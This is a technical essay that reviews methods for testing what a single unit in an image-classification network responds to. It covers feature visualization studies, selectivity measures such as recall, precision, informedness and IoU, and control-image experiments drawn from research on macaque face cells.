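Researchers generated 100 images for each unit of an AlexNet, arranged them in a 10 by 10 panel, and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Anyone who said yes had to name it. Five or six people judged each panel, and the panels covered all 256 conv5 channels, half the units of the next layer and nearly all the output units.

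| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| fc6, the next layer | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% |

In conv5, 4.3% is about 11 channels. For these, viewers mostly agreed on the name (89.5%), but the name matched the class of the most strongly activating photograph only about a third of the time. For channel 183, every viewer saw dogs. The photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Agreement among viewers is therefore better evidence about the pictures than about the unit.

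The 4.3% could understate how many channels are interpretable, because the instructions told people to answer no if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture. A clear stripe detector would therefore count as a failure. It is also unclear how people would have classed a face, which is part of an animal and not quite an object. And because this network was trained separately, its channel 151 need not have anything to do with faces. Still, the figure does show that few conv5 channels have an obvious object in their synthetic images, so the famous examples are not typical of the layer.

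### Predicting what a unit will do

Agreement on a unit's name is weak evidence that the name is right, because everyone can agree and be wrong. A better test is whether the pictures help people predict the unit's behaviour. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on Inception V1, another ImageNet network. Participants saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and had to choose the one that activates the channel strongly, which they would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

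The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images as the reference and 92% of the time with natural photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When people saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, as in many published figures, accuracy fell to about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

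Reassuringly for the method, Borowski and colleagues found that experts did no better than lay people, and that channels picked for their clear pictures gave only slightly, and not significantly, higher scores than random ones. Hand-picking may therefore matter less than feared, at least for this task. Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That seems right for channel 151 too.

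The bigger problem is that the test was deliberately easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. If the references for channel 151 are nine faces and the choice is between a portrait and a mountain, people will choose the portrait even if they think the channel responds to hair. Borowski and colleagues say they were measuring the best possible performance, and that they were surprised at how often people chose correctly for channels whose pictures made little sense.

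Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found one reason why people might succeed without understanding the unit. Using the same kind of task, on two networks from a later study by Zimmermann's group, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000). These images give almost no information about what the unit responds to, so people should have dropped to chance, 50%, but they got 60% right for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

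Viewers could still see the images that activate the unit least, which let them answer by elimination. If those images all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the answer is the other one. Viewers can work this out by grouping pictures by subject, without knowing what the unit responds to. The size of this advantage also differs between networks, which can distort comparisons. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the original task, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored 27 points above its own baseline and ResNet-50 scored 23 above its own.

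It is hard to say how far this undermines the 82% and the 92%, because Colin and colleagues tested other networks. Borowski's team did include a condition without references, in which people were close to chance, but it removed both the weakly and the strongly activating images and so couldn't detect the shortcut. Their participants still beat chance when they saw only a single strongly activating image, which left nothing to eliminate, so elimination can't fully explain the results. Grouping by meaning could explain them, since people can match one portrait to another without knowing which part the unit responds to.

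### Predicting the effect of covering something

The test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) largely prevents that, because both candidates are copies of the same photograph. Each copy has a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered, placed where it lowers the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. People have to say which copy still activates the unit more. This amounts to predicting the result of the sliding-square experiment, which anyone who knows what drives the unit should be able to do.

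The experiment also directly tests the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they isolate the cause of a response and photographs don't. If so, people who see synthetic images should do better on the task. Zimmermann and colleagues gave separate groups of 50 crowdworkers different references for channels of Inception V1: nine synthetic images, nine top images, a mixture of the two, top images blurred except for the most important patch, or no images.

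The group with synthetic images was right about 67% of the time. The groups with other kinds of reference got 66 to 67%, and the group with no references got 60%. Two of the researchers took the whole test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the crowdworkers' scores. Simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer region.

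This result is a reason for caution when interpreting a unit from its images. The reference images improved accuracy by about seven points over no references, and the synthetic ones had no measurable advantage in the one respect in which they are supposed to be better. The test is limited by the size of the squares. For a face unit, one square could cover both eyes and the nose, so the test would not show whether the eyes matter. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects, but telling "face" from "eyes" or "skin" depends on the harder cases, where the effects are similar.

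Colin and colleagues later replaced the two-way choice with two other tasks. In one, people click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be, and in the other they describe the feature in their own words. The features were combinations of activations in six vision transformers, rather than single channels. They were found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each feature, people saw a synthetic image, nine top images and maps of where the feature was active. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. All four foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use, scored lower than this ImageNet-trained transformer, which was similar in size.

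People can evidently locate many features from such pictures. Because everyone saw all three kinds of hint together, the study doesn't show how much the synthetic image contributed. For someone interpreting a single unit, its most useful finding is that people were surest of their descriptions for DINOv2, the network whose features they located worst. The study covered only six networks and used another model to score the descriptions, so this pattern may not hold generally, but it is a good reason not to treat a strong impression of a face as evidence in itself.

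### Do synthetic images take the same path through the network?

All these studies examine what people learn from the images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network processes a synthetic image the way it processes a photograph. If it doesn't, the image may activate the intended unit without showing why photographs activate it.

They used an unmodified Inception V1 and synthetic images for its output units, where the right answer is known: the unit for a class should respond to that class. At each layer they compared the pattern of activations for a synthetic image with the patterns for photographs, using a rank correlation $\rho$, and put the result on a scale set by photographs alone:

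$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic, same class}} - \rho_{\text{photos, different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{photos, same class}} - \rho_{\text{photos, different classes}}}$$

A synthetic cat scores 1 if it resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

The value stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even a high value there wouldn't prove that the activations arose in the same way. They conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes natural ones.

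That conclusion is a little stronger than the result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the early layers should differ, since a smeared, oddly coloured picture has different edges and textures from a photograph. They object to the low correlations in the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. But the correlation is computed over every activation in a layer. A synthetic image of a cat could excite the few channels that matter for "cat" just as a photograph does, and the correlation would still be low if hundreds of other channels responded differently. The check shows that the two kinds of image produce very different activations in most of the network, which is reason enough to distrust a synthetic image that no other evidence supports.

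The check needs adapting for channel 151 because a hidden unit has no known right answer. One could compare the channel's synthetic images with its top images at layers conv1 to conv4, using the top images of other channels as the baseline. Passing would not prove much, because Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient.

They also prove a theorem about what such images can guarantee. It treats a unit as a function $f$ from images to activations between 0 and 1, and gives the viewer the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values. From these the viewer has to predict $f(x)$ for any other image. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that no method of prediction is guaranteed to do better. For every $f$ there is another function $f'$ of the same type, with the same two images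 and the same two values, for which the prediction $\hat f$ satisfies

$$\sup_x \left|f'(x) - \hat f(x)\right| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

For example, two channels could both reach 1 on the same synthetic face and 0 on the same grey picture. On a picture of an orange with two dents, one could reach 0.9 and the other 0. A viewer who has seen only the face and the grey picture must predict the same value for both channels on the orange, and that prediction will be off by at least 0.45 for one of them.

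The result holds for arbitrary functions, for neural networks, and for networks trained to minimise their error on data. A second theorem shows that one can't even be sure whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Certainty requires knowing far more about the function, for instance that it is constant or a straight line in a single variable. Knowing a sufficiently low limit on how fast the activation can change between images also helps, but only in telling whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

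The theorem covers the worst-case function and image, and assumes the viewer has only the two extremes. Real viewers often have several synthetic images and some photographs, and the images they care about are not the worst possible ones. Because the theorem rules out only a guarantee of correct prediction, it is consistent with Borowski's participants predicting a unit's response well above chance. It does mean that the synthetic image alone can't prove that channel 151 is a face detector.

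Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who can alter a network can make its visualisations misleading, which matters mainly when the network comes from an untrusted source.

None of these researchers reject the method. Geirhos and colleagues write that synthetic images are useful for studying hidden units, but recommend them for exploring rather than confirming, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples. *Feature Visualization* had made a similar concession seven years earlier: "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." It presents the method as one building block to combine with other tools.

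The pictures for channel 151 suggest several things it might respond to: human faces, faces of any animal, a pair of dark spots on something lighter, or skin with a rounded edge. These hypotheses predict different activations for some photographs, such as those of a lion, a bare shoulder or a face in profile, so measuring the channel's activation on many such photographs can distinguish between them.

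## Measuring selectivity over all images: hits, misses and false alarms

Calling channel 151 a face detector makes a claim about every image the network might receive, including the faces that don't activate the channel and the other things that do. Testing that claim requires a large set of images with face labels.

### Labels, and one number per image

Yosinski and colleagues had no face labels for ImageNet in 2015, but Yang and colleagues have since released a set along with their experiments on blurred faces. Amazon's face-detection software first drew a box around every face it found, and crowdworkers then corrected the boxes. This gave 243,198 images with at least one face and 1,187,895 without.

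The labels contain some mistakes that could make channel 151 look more selective for human faces than it is. Two graduate students checked 20 classes that the team had chosen for being difficult, and found about one missed face and slightly more than one false box per 50 images. Many of the false boxes are on animals. In 50 photographs of gorillas, the software drew 32 false boxes, and 7 remained after the crowdworkers had finished. A channel that responds to cats and lions may well respond to gorillas too, and its responses to the mislabelled gorillas would then count as hits. The labels also cover only human faces, so testing the claim "faces of any kind" requires labelling the animals separately.

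The channel produces 169 values per image, but counting hits, misses and false alarms requires a single value. The highest value is the natural choice because a small face activates only a few cells, so an average over the whole map would mostly measure the size of the face. However, using the highest value means that an image without a face counts as a false alarm if any of the 169 cells crosses the threshold. If each cell had a 0.1% chance of doing so, and the cells were independent, about 16% of those images would be false alarms. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring cells are far from independent, but it still means that results based on the maximum aren't comparable with results based on the average.

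A useful first step is to plot the unit's activations for all the images, with one histogram for images with faces and another for images without, on the same axis. Gale's team used jitterplots, which show each image as a dot placed by its activation, with a random height so that the dots don't cover each other. Either kind of plot shows whether the two groups separate, overlap, or differ only at the highest activations, where the top images come from.

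### Four counts and a ratio of averages

Once there is a threshold, every image falls into one of four groups. A hit ($H$) is a face image above the threshold, and a miss ($M$) is a face image below it. A false alarm ($F$) is a non-face image above the threshold, and a correct rejection ($R$) is a non-face image below it. All the usual measures except the contrast index combine these counts. The contrast index needs no threshold because it compares the average activation on face images ($A$) with the average on all others ($B$). The last column gives the values for the invented channel described earlier, which was active on 30% of 1,700 face images and 10% of 8,300 others.

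| Measure | Formula | Invented channel |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | $H/(H+M)$ | 510/1,700 = 30% |
| Specificity | $R/(R+F)$ | 7,470/8,300 = 90% |
| Precision | $H/(H+F)$ | 510/1,340 = 38% |
| Informedness | recall + specificity − 1 | 0.20 |
| Contrast index | $(A-B)/(A+B)$ | (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.50 |

Informedness is the share of face images that activate a unit above the threshold minus the share of other images that do. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that exceeds the threshold equally often for both kinds of image. Gale and colleagues computed it for every class at every threshold and reported each unit's best value. Taking the best value slightly overstates selectivity, so it is better to choose the threshold on half the images and measure informedness on the other half.

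Machine learning researchers call the contrast index class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), and neuroscientists who record from brain cells call it the face-selectivity index. An index of 1/3 means that the response to faces is twice as strong as the response to everything else, and an index of 0.9 means that it is 19 times as strong.

A high index can mean very little. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that responds to only one image. Its index for that image's class is 1, the maximum, although it misses all the other members of the class. They also constructed a unit that responds strongly to every image and slightly more strongly to those of one class. Its index is only 0.06, even though a threshold could separate that class perfectly.

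Units in AlexNet show the first problem. One unit in fc6, the layer after conv5, had an index of 0.93 for its best class, but only 1 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to that class. Another, in fc7, scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan". In a layer where most units do not respond to most images, a few strong responses are enough to give a class a high average relative to the rest. The index can therefore show that a unit is face-selective, but not that it is a face detector.

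### A butterfly unit with almost perfect top images

The clearest example in the study is unit 1199 of fc6, which responds to monarch butterflies. Gale and colleagues recorded its activation for the 721,536 ImageNet images that AlexNet classified correctly, of which 1,241 show monarchs. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 0.98. Earlier work called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same thing, and unit 1199 easily meets that criterion. Its contrast index is 0.92, so it responds about 24 times as strongly to monarchs as to everything else.

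But the top 60 contain only 5% of the monarchs. The other 1,182 are spread over the rest of the activation range, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all.

Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also more images of other things. At the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82), Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of over 99%. Here they mean the share of images above the threshold that don't show monarchs, which is 1 minus the precision. Their methods section instead defines the false-alarm rate as the share of images without monarchs that lie above the threshold, which can be much lower.

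For this unit the two numbers are very far apart. Since 72 monarchs sit at zero, recall can't exceed 94% at any threshold above zero. With an informedness of 0.82, that leaves at most 12% of the other images above the threshold. So the false-alarm rate is at most 12% in the first sense and about 99% in the second, for the same unit at the same threshold. (Strictly, the published scores allow no more than 98.7% in the second sense, but nothing depends on the difference.)

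The gap arises because monarchs are rare. They make up 0.17% of the images, so 12% of the other images is far more than all the monarch images combined.

### What rarity does to precision

If a share $p$ of all images contains the target, and the unit has recall $r$ and passes a share $f$ of the other images, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

An invented unit with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9, so that $f$ is 0.1, illustrates the effect. The last column shows the highest $f$ at which at least half of the images above the threshold would contain the target.

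| Share of images with the target | Precision | Highest $f$ for a precision of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17% (monarchs) | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 17% (faces in ImageNet) | 65% | 18% |
| 50% (balanced test set) | 90% | 90% |

The unit is the same in all three rows. Gale and colleagues consider it reasonable to require that a detector have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. By that standard, the unit would fail badly as a monarch detector but pass as a face detector. Whether hits outnumber false alarms depends on how common the target is, so a unit can be classed as a detector or not only for a particular mix of images. Recall and specificity don't change with the share of faces as long as the kinds of image within the face and non-face groups stay the same, so it makes sense to report them first, and then the precision for a stated share of faces.

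The butterfly unit looks much better in a balanced set. If half the images were monarchs, at least 88% of the images that activated it above its best threshold would be monarchs. That figure doesn't show how well the unit would work alone as a detector, because far fewer than half of all pictures are monarchs. But the network's next layer combines thousands of units, so one that considerably raises the odds of "monarch" can be useful even if most images above its threshold show something else.

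### How much of this applies to faces

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their test couldn't show whether this holds for faces, because it used ImageNet's classes as labels and "face" isn't one of them, so even a perfect face detector would have failed.

A perfect face detector would be active on exactly the 17% of ImageNet's images that contain a face. Its best-matching class would probably be "bridegroom", where Yang and colleagues found faces in 97.5% of the images, the highest share of any class. If that class is average in size, the unit's informedness for "bridegroom" would be about 0.81, and 99.4% of the images that activate it would not be bridegrooms. These numbers are almost the same as the butterfly unit's, and the face detector would have been reported as a poor bridegroom detector.

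The criticism of the evidence applies to channel 151 too. The monarch unit had a precision of 0.98 among its top images and responded 24 times as strongly to monarchs on average, yet it missed 95% of them at the threshold used. The published evidence for channel 151 consists of nine top images, some synthetic ones and a demonstration, which does not rule out a similar miss rate. The 99% false-alarm figure does not carry over, because faces are about a hundred times as common in ImageNet as monarchs.

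For one of their stricter measures, they ranked the images by activation and counted how many of the target class came before the first image of any other class. The best unit in their sample, again for monarchs, reached only 8% of its class. With face labels this measure would be very fragile, because a single face that the crowdworkers had missed could rank near the top and reduce the score to almost nothing. They also report recall at 95% precision, which is a better choice for faces because it tolerates a few such errors.

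### Network Dissection: comparing the map with a labelled mask

The counts so far treat an image as one item, so a channel gets credit for a picture with a face in it even if it was responding to the sofa. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, introduced a method that also asks for the right location. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have outlined objects and parts of objects, with 1,197 labels ranging from colours to whole scenes. For one channel it works as follows:

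1. Run all the images through the network and collect the values of every cell in every map.
2. Set a threshold $T$ that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image by interpolation, with each value anchored at the centre of its cell's receptive field.
4. Mark the area where the enlarged map reaches $T$. Call this area $M(x)$ for image $x$.
5. For each label, compare $M(x)$ with the area $L(x)$ that people outlined, and add up over the images:

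$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L(x)|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the region where a channel responds strongly and the region annotated with a label, divided by the area they cover together. The channel gets the label with the highest IoU, and Bau and colleagues call it a detector for that label if the IoU is above 0.04.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the two areas are equally large and share a fraction $s$ of their size, the IoU is $s/(2-s)$, which reaches 0.04 when $s$ is 7.7%. A unit can therefore count as a "head detector" even if more than 92% of the area it marks is not on a head. The threshold is still well above chance, since two areas that each cover 0.5% of the pixels, placed at random, would share only about 0.5% of their size.

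Bau and colleagues accept a cut-off of 0.04 because a different value changes the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks. They don't claim that a unit becomes a good detector at 0.04. Their argument is fair for comparing whole networks, which was their purpose, but it doesn't justify using the cut-off to determine what a single channel does.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give a better reason for the 0.5% in step 2. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, they tried looser thresholds and found that units then matched general labels such as colours. At the tight threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a looser one the best label for both was "brown". A looser threshold could similarly change a face channel's label to some skin-like colour. Whether "painting" or "brown" is the better description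 depends on whether later layers use the moderate activations or only the strong ones, and the IoU doesn't measure that.

### Head units

The method usually labels face-like units "head". Bau and colleagues show one such unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which people looking at its top images had called "face". They also show a unit labeled "muzzle" that people had called "animal face". The difference between "head" and "face" matters because the "head" label also covers heads seen from behind. A channel that responded to hair could do well on this label, and a channel that responded only to the area around the eyes could do badly.

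In three AlexNets trained without human labels, the best head units reported scored 0.091 in the network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, 0.061 in the one trained to predict the sounds that go with a picture, and 0.056 in the one trained to add colour to grey images. For areas of equal size, these scores correspond to an overlap of 11 to 17%. The best train unit reported, in a much deeper network, scored 0.293, or an overlap of about 45%.

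The low scores for heads do not prove poor detection, because the threshold limits how much area a channel can mark. If heads covered 2% of all pixels and the channel marked 0.5%, all of it on heads, the IoU would be 0.25 even if every head contained a marked spot. A score of 0.09 could come from a channel that marks a small spot on most heads and little else, or from one that misses most heads and marks many other things. Distinguishing these cases requires counting hits, misses and false alarms per image.

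The IoU score catches some mistakes that top images hide. Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of conv5 with 256 random mixtures of them, which together contain the same information. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. For heads, a concept very close to faces, one mixture looked as convincing as a real channel because its top images consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single channel.

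Zhou and colleagues also asked crowdworkers whether the labels fitted the highlighted patches in a unit's top images. For conv5 channels labelled with an object part, the workers accepted 75% of the method's labels and 88% of the descriptions written by other people. They therefore rejected about a quarter of the method's part labels even on the top images, where a label is most likely to look right.

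Gale and colleagues object that units labeled by this method often have few images of the labeled object among their top images. They took units that the method had identified as bus detectors and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of which belonged to a bus class. In GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, 8 of the 25 bus units had no buses among their top 100 images. The best unit in the three networks they tested had only 58 bus images in its top 100.

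The objection is strong against the word "detector" and weaker against the labels themselves. ImageNet assigns one class to each image, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if it contains a bus. Buses also made up only 0.3% of the test images, so 58 in the top 100 is almost 200 times the number expected by chance. But a unit with no buses in its top 100 is hard to defend as a bus detector, whatever its IoU. I would treat a "head" label the same way, as a reason to do the count rather than a replacement for it.

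### A face neuron measured on 37,000 images

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) reported a full count for a face unit in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, before AlexNet became famous. They trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct its input from sparse activations, using 10 million unlabeled still images from YouTube videos. The network is not convolutional because each position has its own weights. A "neuron" in their study is therefore a unit at a single position, not a channel.

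They tested every neuron on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces from a collection of photographs called Labeled Faces in the Wild and the rest were random ImageNet images. For each neuron they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds and kept the best accuracy, the share of images on the correct side. The best neuron reached 81.7%. Since 64.8% of the images were not from the face collection, a program that always answered "no face" would already get 64.8%, and the other baselines are also more informative than the headline number:

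| What was tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in a one-layer network | 71.0% |
| Best neuron after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% |
| Best neuron in the full network | 81.7% |

Le and colleagues chose the best neuron and threshold on the same images they used for the final score, which would normally be a serious problem. But they did the same for the random network, and it scored only about two percentage points higher than always answering "no face". Selection is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 81.7% score.

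The templates' score is more worrying. A template is a patch from a training image, and its response is its similarity to the test image. Since the best one scores 74%, a good part of the task can be solved by matching the rough layout of a portrait, with something light and oval in the middle. The faces also come from a different collection than the other images, so any general difference in framing or style helps to separate them. The neuron's real improvement is its 7.7-point lead over the best template.

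An error in the other direction is also possible, because their procedure did not remove faces from the random ImageNet images. If these contain faces as often as the images that Yang's team labelled, about 4,000 of them show one, and a correct response to any of those would have been counted as a false alarm. The neuron made about 6,770 errors in total, so this could matter quite a lot.

Accuracy limits the possible values of recall and precision but doesn't determine them. With 6,770 errors in total, hits must outnumber false alarms, and they also outnumber misses unless nearly all the errors are misses. That isn't the case, because Le and colleagues show histograms in which most faces lie above zero and most other images below it. The neuron is therefore a face detector on this test set by the standard of Gale and colleagues.

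Precision might fall below half if fewer of the images showed faces. Suppose that recall and specificity are both 81.7%, which is one way to get the published accuracy. Precision is then 71% in the test set, where 35% of the images are from the face collection. If only 17% of the images showed faces, as in ImageNet, precision would be 48%.

As a control, Le and colleagues ran a face detector over the training set, removed every image in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best neuron then did slightly worse than the best template. Evidently the neuron depends on having had images of people to learn from, and isn't just a by-product of the network's structure. But removing those images also removed hair, necks and shoulders, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of faces.

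They also shifted and resized 10 face images and used 10 sequences of turning heads, and the neuron's average response remained strong. They conclude from these tests, the top 48 images and a synthetic image that the neuron has learned "the concept of faces". The count supports a much weaker claim. Other neurons in the same network were best at detecting cat faces (74.8%) and human bodies (76.7%), and running the face neuron on those two test sets would have been an easy way to find out how specific it is.

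### Labelling images by level of activation

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) show in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* what can be done with a few hundred labelled images when a million aren't available. They studied CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with their captions, and found units in its image network that respond to particular people. One of these responds to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies, and also to slogans on hats.

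"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes a unit that responds to Donald Trump. The team collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them into categories by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated the unit above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Weaker activations were less specific. The unit also responded, though less strongly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, found that what some units respond to changes quite abruptly between medium and strong activations, which no single average could reveal.

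Labels of this kind give the precision in each band of activation. They don't give recall directly, because the researcher decides how many images to take from each band, but one can calculate it if one also knows how many images in the whole dataset fall in each band. Here is an invented example for a face channel:

| Activation | Share of all images | Faces among the labelled sample | Faces as a share of all images |
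|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 95% | 0.95% |
| Medium | 9% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Low or zero | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Faces make up 14.45% of all images. A threshold at the bottom of the high band gives a precision of 95% and a recall of under 7% (0.95/14.45). Lowering the threshold to the bottom of the medium band reduces precision to about 55% and raises recall to 38%. Labelling a hundred images per band would take an afternoon and be enough for a rough estimate. The lowest band contains most of the images, so finding 7 faces in that band's sample instead of 10 would raise the second recall figure from 38% to 46%. It is therefore worth using most of the labels on the lowest band.

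A low activation may also affect the network's output less than a high one. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* reports that a unit in CLIP significantly affects the output through later parts of the network for fewer than 2% of images. That study examined a different kind of network from AlexNet, but its result suggests weighting the bands by their effect on the output as well as by how many images they contain.

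Recall depends on which faces are in the test set. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the person units in CLIP with unit 483 of Inception V1, which responds to human faces in photographs but not significantly to drawings of them. This unit could have excellent recall on photographs alone, but its recall would fall by roughly half if half the faces in the test set were drawings. The number of false alarms similarly depends on which images without faces are included.

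## Using control images to find out what about a face drives the unit

It makes sense to choose some of the images without faces as controls, which keep some properties of a face and remove others. If channel 151 responds as strongly to a bare shoulder as to a portrait, "skin" describes it better than "face" does, even if the channel responds to nearly every face.

### Descriptions that fit channel 151 equally well

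Channel 151's responses to a cat and lions count against "human face" and "bare human skin". At least four other descriptions fit all the published evidence, but they predict different responses to other pictures:

| Description | Bare shoulder | Orange with two dents | Upside-down face | Back of a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face of a human or other animal | weak | weak | probably weaker than upright | weak |
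| Two dark spots on something lighter | weak | strong | strong | weak |
| Skin or short fur with a rounded edge | strong | weak | strong | moderate |
| Outline of a head with hair or fur around it | weak | weak | strong | strong |

The webcam demonstration can't show what about a face drives the channel. When a person steps back, turns or dims the light, the eyes, skin and hair all change together, so a channel that responds to any one of them will seem to respond to the face. The channel may also respond a little to each and most strongly to the combination, in which case many of its responses would be intermediate.

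### A test plan

Each control below tests whether the properties it keeps are enough to activate the unit.

| Control image | What it keeps from a face | What a weak response rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Face cut into shuffled tiles | local texture and colour | texture or colour alone |
| Upside-down face | every part and the distances between parts | descriptions that ignore which way up the picture is |
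| Eyes or mouth alone | one part | that part alone |
| Hands, arms, bare shoulders | skin and rounded edges | skin alone |
| Round object with two dark spots | the rough layout of light and dark | that layout alone |
| Animal face | eyes, nose and mouth in their usual order | "face of any kind" |
| Body with the head out of the picture | neck, shoulders, clothes | the usual surroundings of a face |
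| Illusory face in an object | a face-like arrangement in other materials | the arrangement alone |

A strong response to a control image is just as informative, because it shows that the unit doesn't need whatever the control lacks. If channel 151 responds strongly to hands, it doesn't need eyes. But a part can be necessary without being sufficient. If a channel doesn't respond to an isolated eye, and covering both eyes in a portrait stops its response, then it needs the eyes and something else. It takes both experiments to show this.

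The simplest way to measure how strongly the unit responds to each kind of picture is to choose a threshold beforehand, using other images, and find the share of pictures for which the unit's response exceeds it. Suppose the response exceeds the threshold for 80% of intact faces, 55% of isolated eyes, 6% of shuffled faces and 4% of ordinary objects. Texture and colour then explain almost none of the response to faces, while eyes explain much of it. With a hundred pictures of each kind, the standard error of each share is at most five percentage points, which is small enough for differences this large.

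Tile size determines what shuffling removes. In a face 160 pixels wide, an eye is roughly 30 pixels wide. A tile of 40 pixels can hold a whole eye, so a channel that responds to single eyes may stay active. Tiles of 20 pixels cut through every eye and mouth, so a weak response shows only that the channel depends on something larger than a tile. It helps to use both sizes.

Shuffling also adds straight seams, which the edge filters in the first layer will pick up. To check whether the seams matter, one can assemble a face from tiles of several people, which adds seams but keeps the features in their proper places.

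Turning a face upside down adds no seams and leaves its colours and contrasts unchanged. However, a network trained mostly on upright photographs may respond less to anything upside down, so the test should also include inverted objects. Illusory faces need matched controls too. Wardle's team paired each illusory face with a similar object that doesn't look like a face, and the difference in response within a pair is more informative than the response to the illusory face alone.

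### What these tests found in monkeys

Many of these controls come from research on face cells, which are neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. They are in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that helps to recognise objects. Neuroscientists have studied them mostly in macaques.

Three cells could all be called "face-selective" even if one responds to the spacing of the eyes, another to the curve of the hairline and the third to the colour of the cheeks. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) write in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* that the term "provides no information about the features used to encode a face".

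Parde and colleagues measured the 512 units in the top layer of their network, which identifies people from photographs, on 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people. On average, a person's identity accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's response. About 72% of the units also distinguished men from women, but gender accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation. A list of factors with a statistically significant effect would therefore include gender for most units, even though it barely affects their responses.

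In monkeys, too, the controls turned up responses that the name "face cell" doesn't suggest:

- *Parts.* Bardon, with Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman (2022), notes that face cells also respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes. To look for the features involved, the team used a generator to evolve images that excite the cells and asked people to judge the results.
- *Illusory faces.* *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports recordings from macaques looking at 100 illusory faces and 100 matched objects. Some sites did prefer the illusory faces, but, as the title indicates, single parts of the objects explained the responses better than the face-like arrangement did.
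- *Context.* *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* describes face cells in two macaques that responded to the place above a body where a face ought to be, even when something else was there.
- *Colour.* Duyck, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, found that many face cells prefer warm colours, but so do cells that aren't face-selective. Pictures of faces that differed only in colour, with no contrast between light and dark, excited face cells only weakly.

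The context result is a good reason to include headless bodies when testing channel 151, because a conv5 cell with a small face in its receptive field nearly always has a neck and shoulders there too. The colour result is also a reason to show every face in grey. If the channel still responds, skin colour isn't necessary. If the response falls, grey versions of ordinary objects will show whether the channel responds more strongly to colour images in general.

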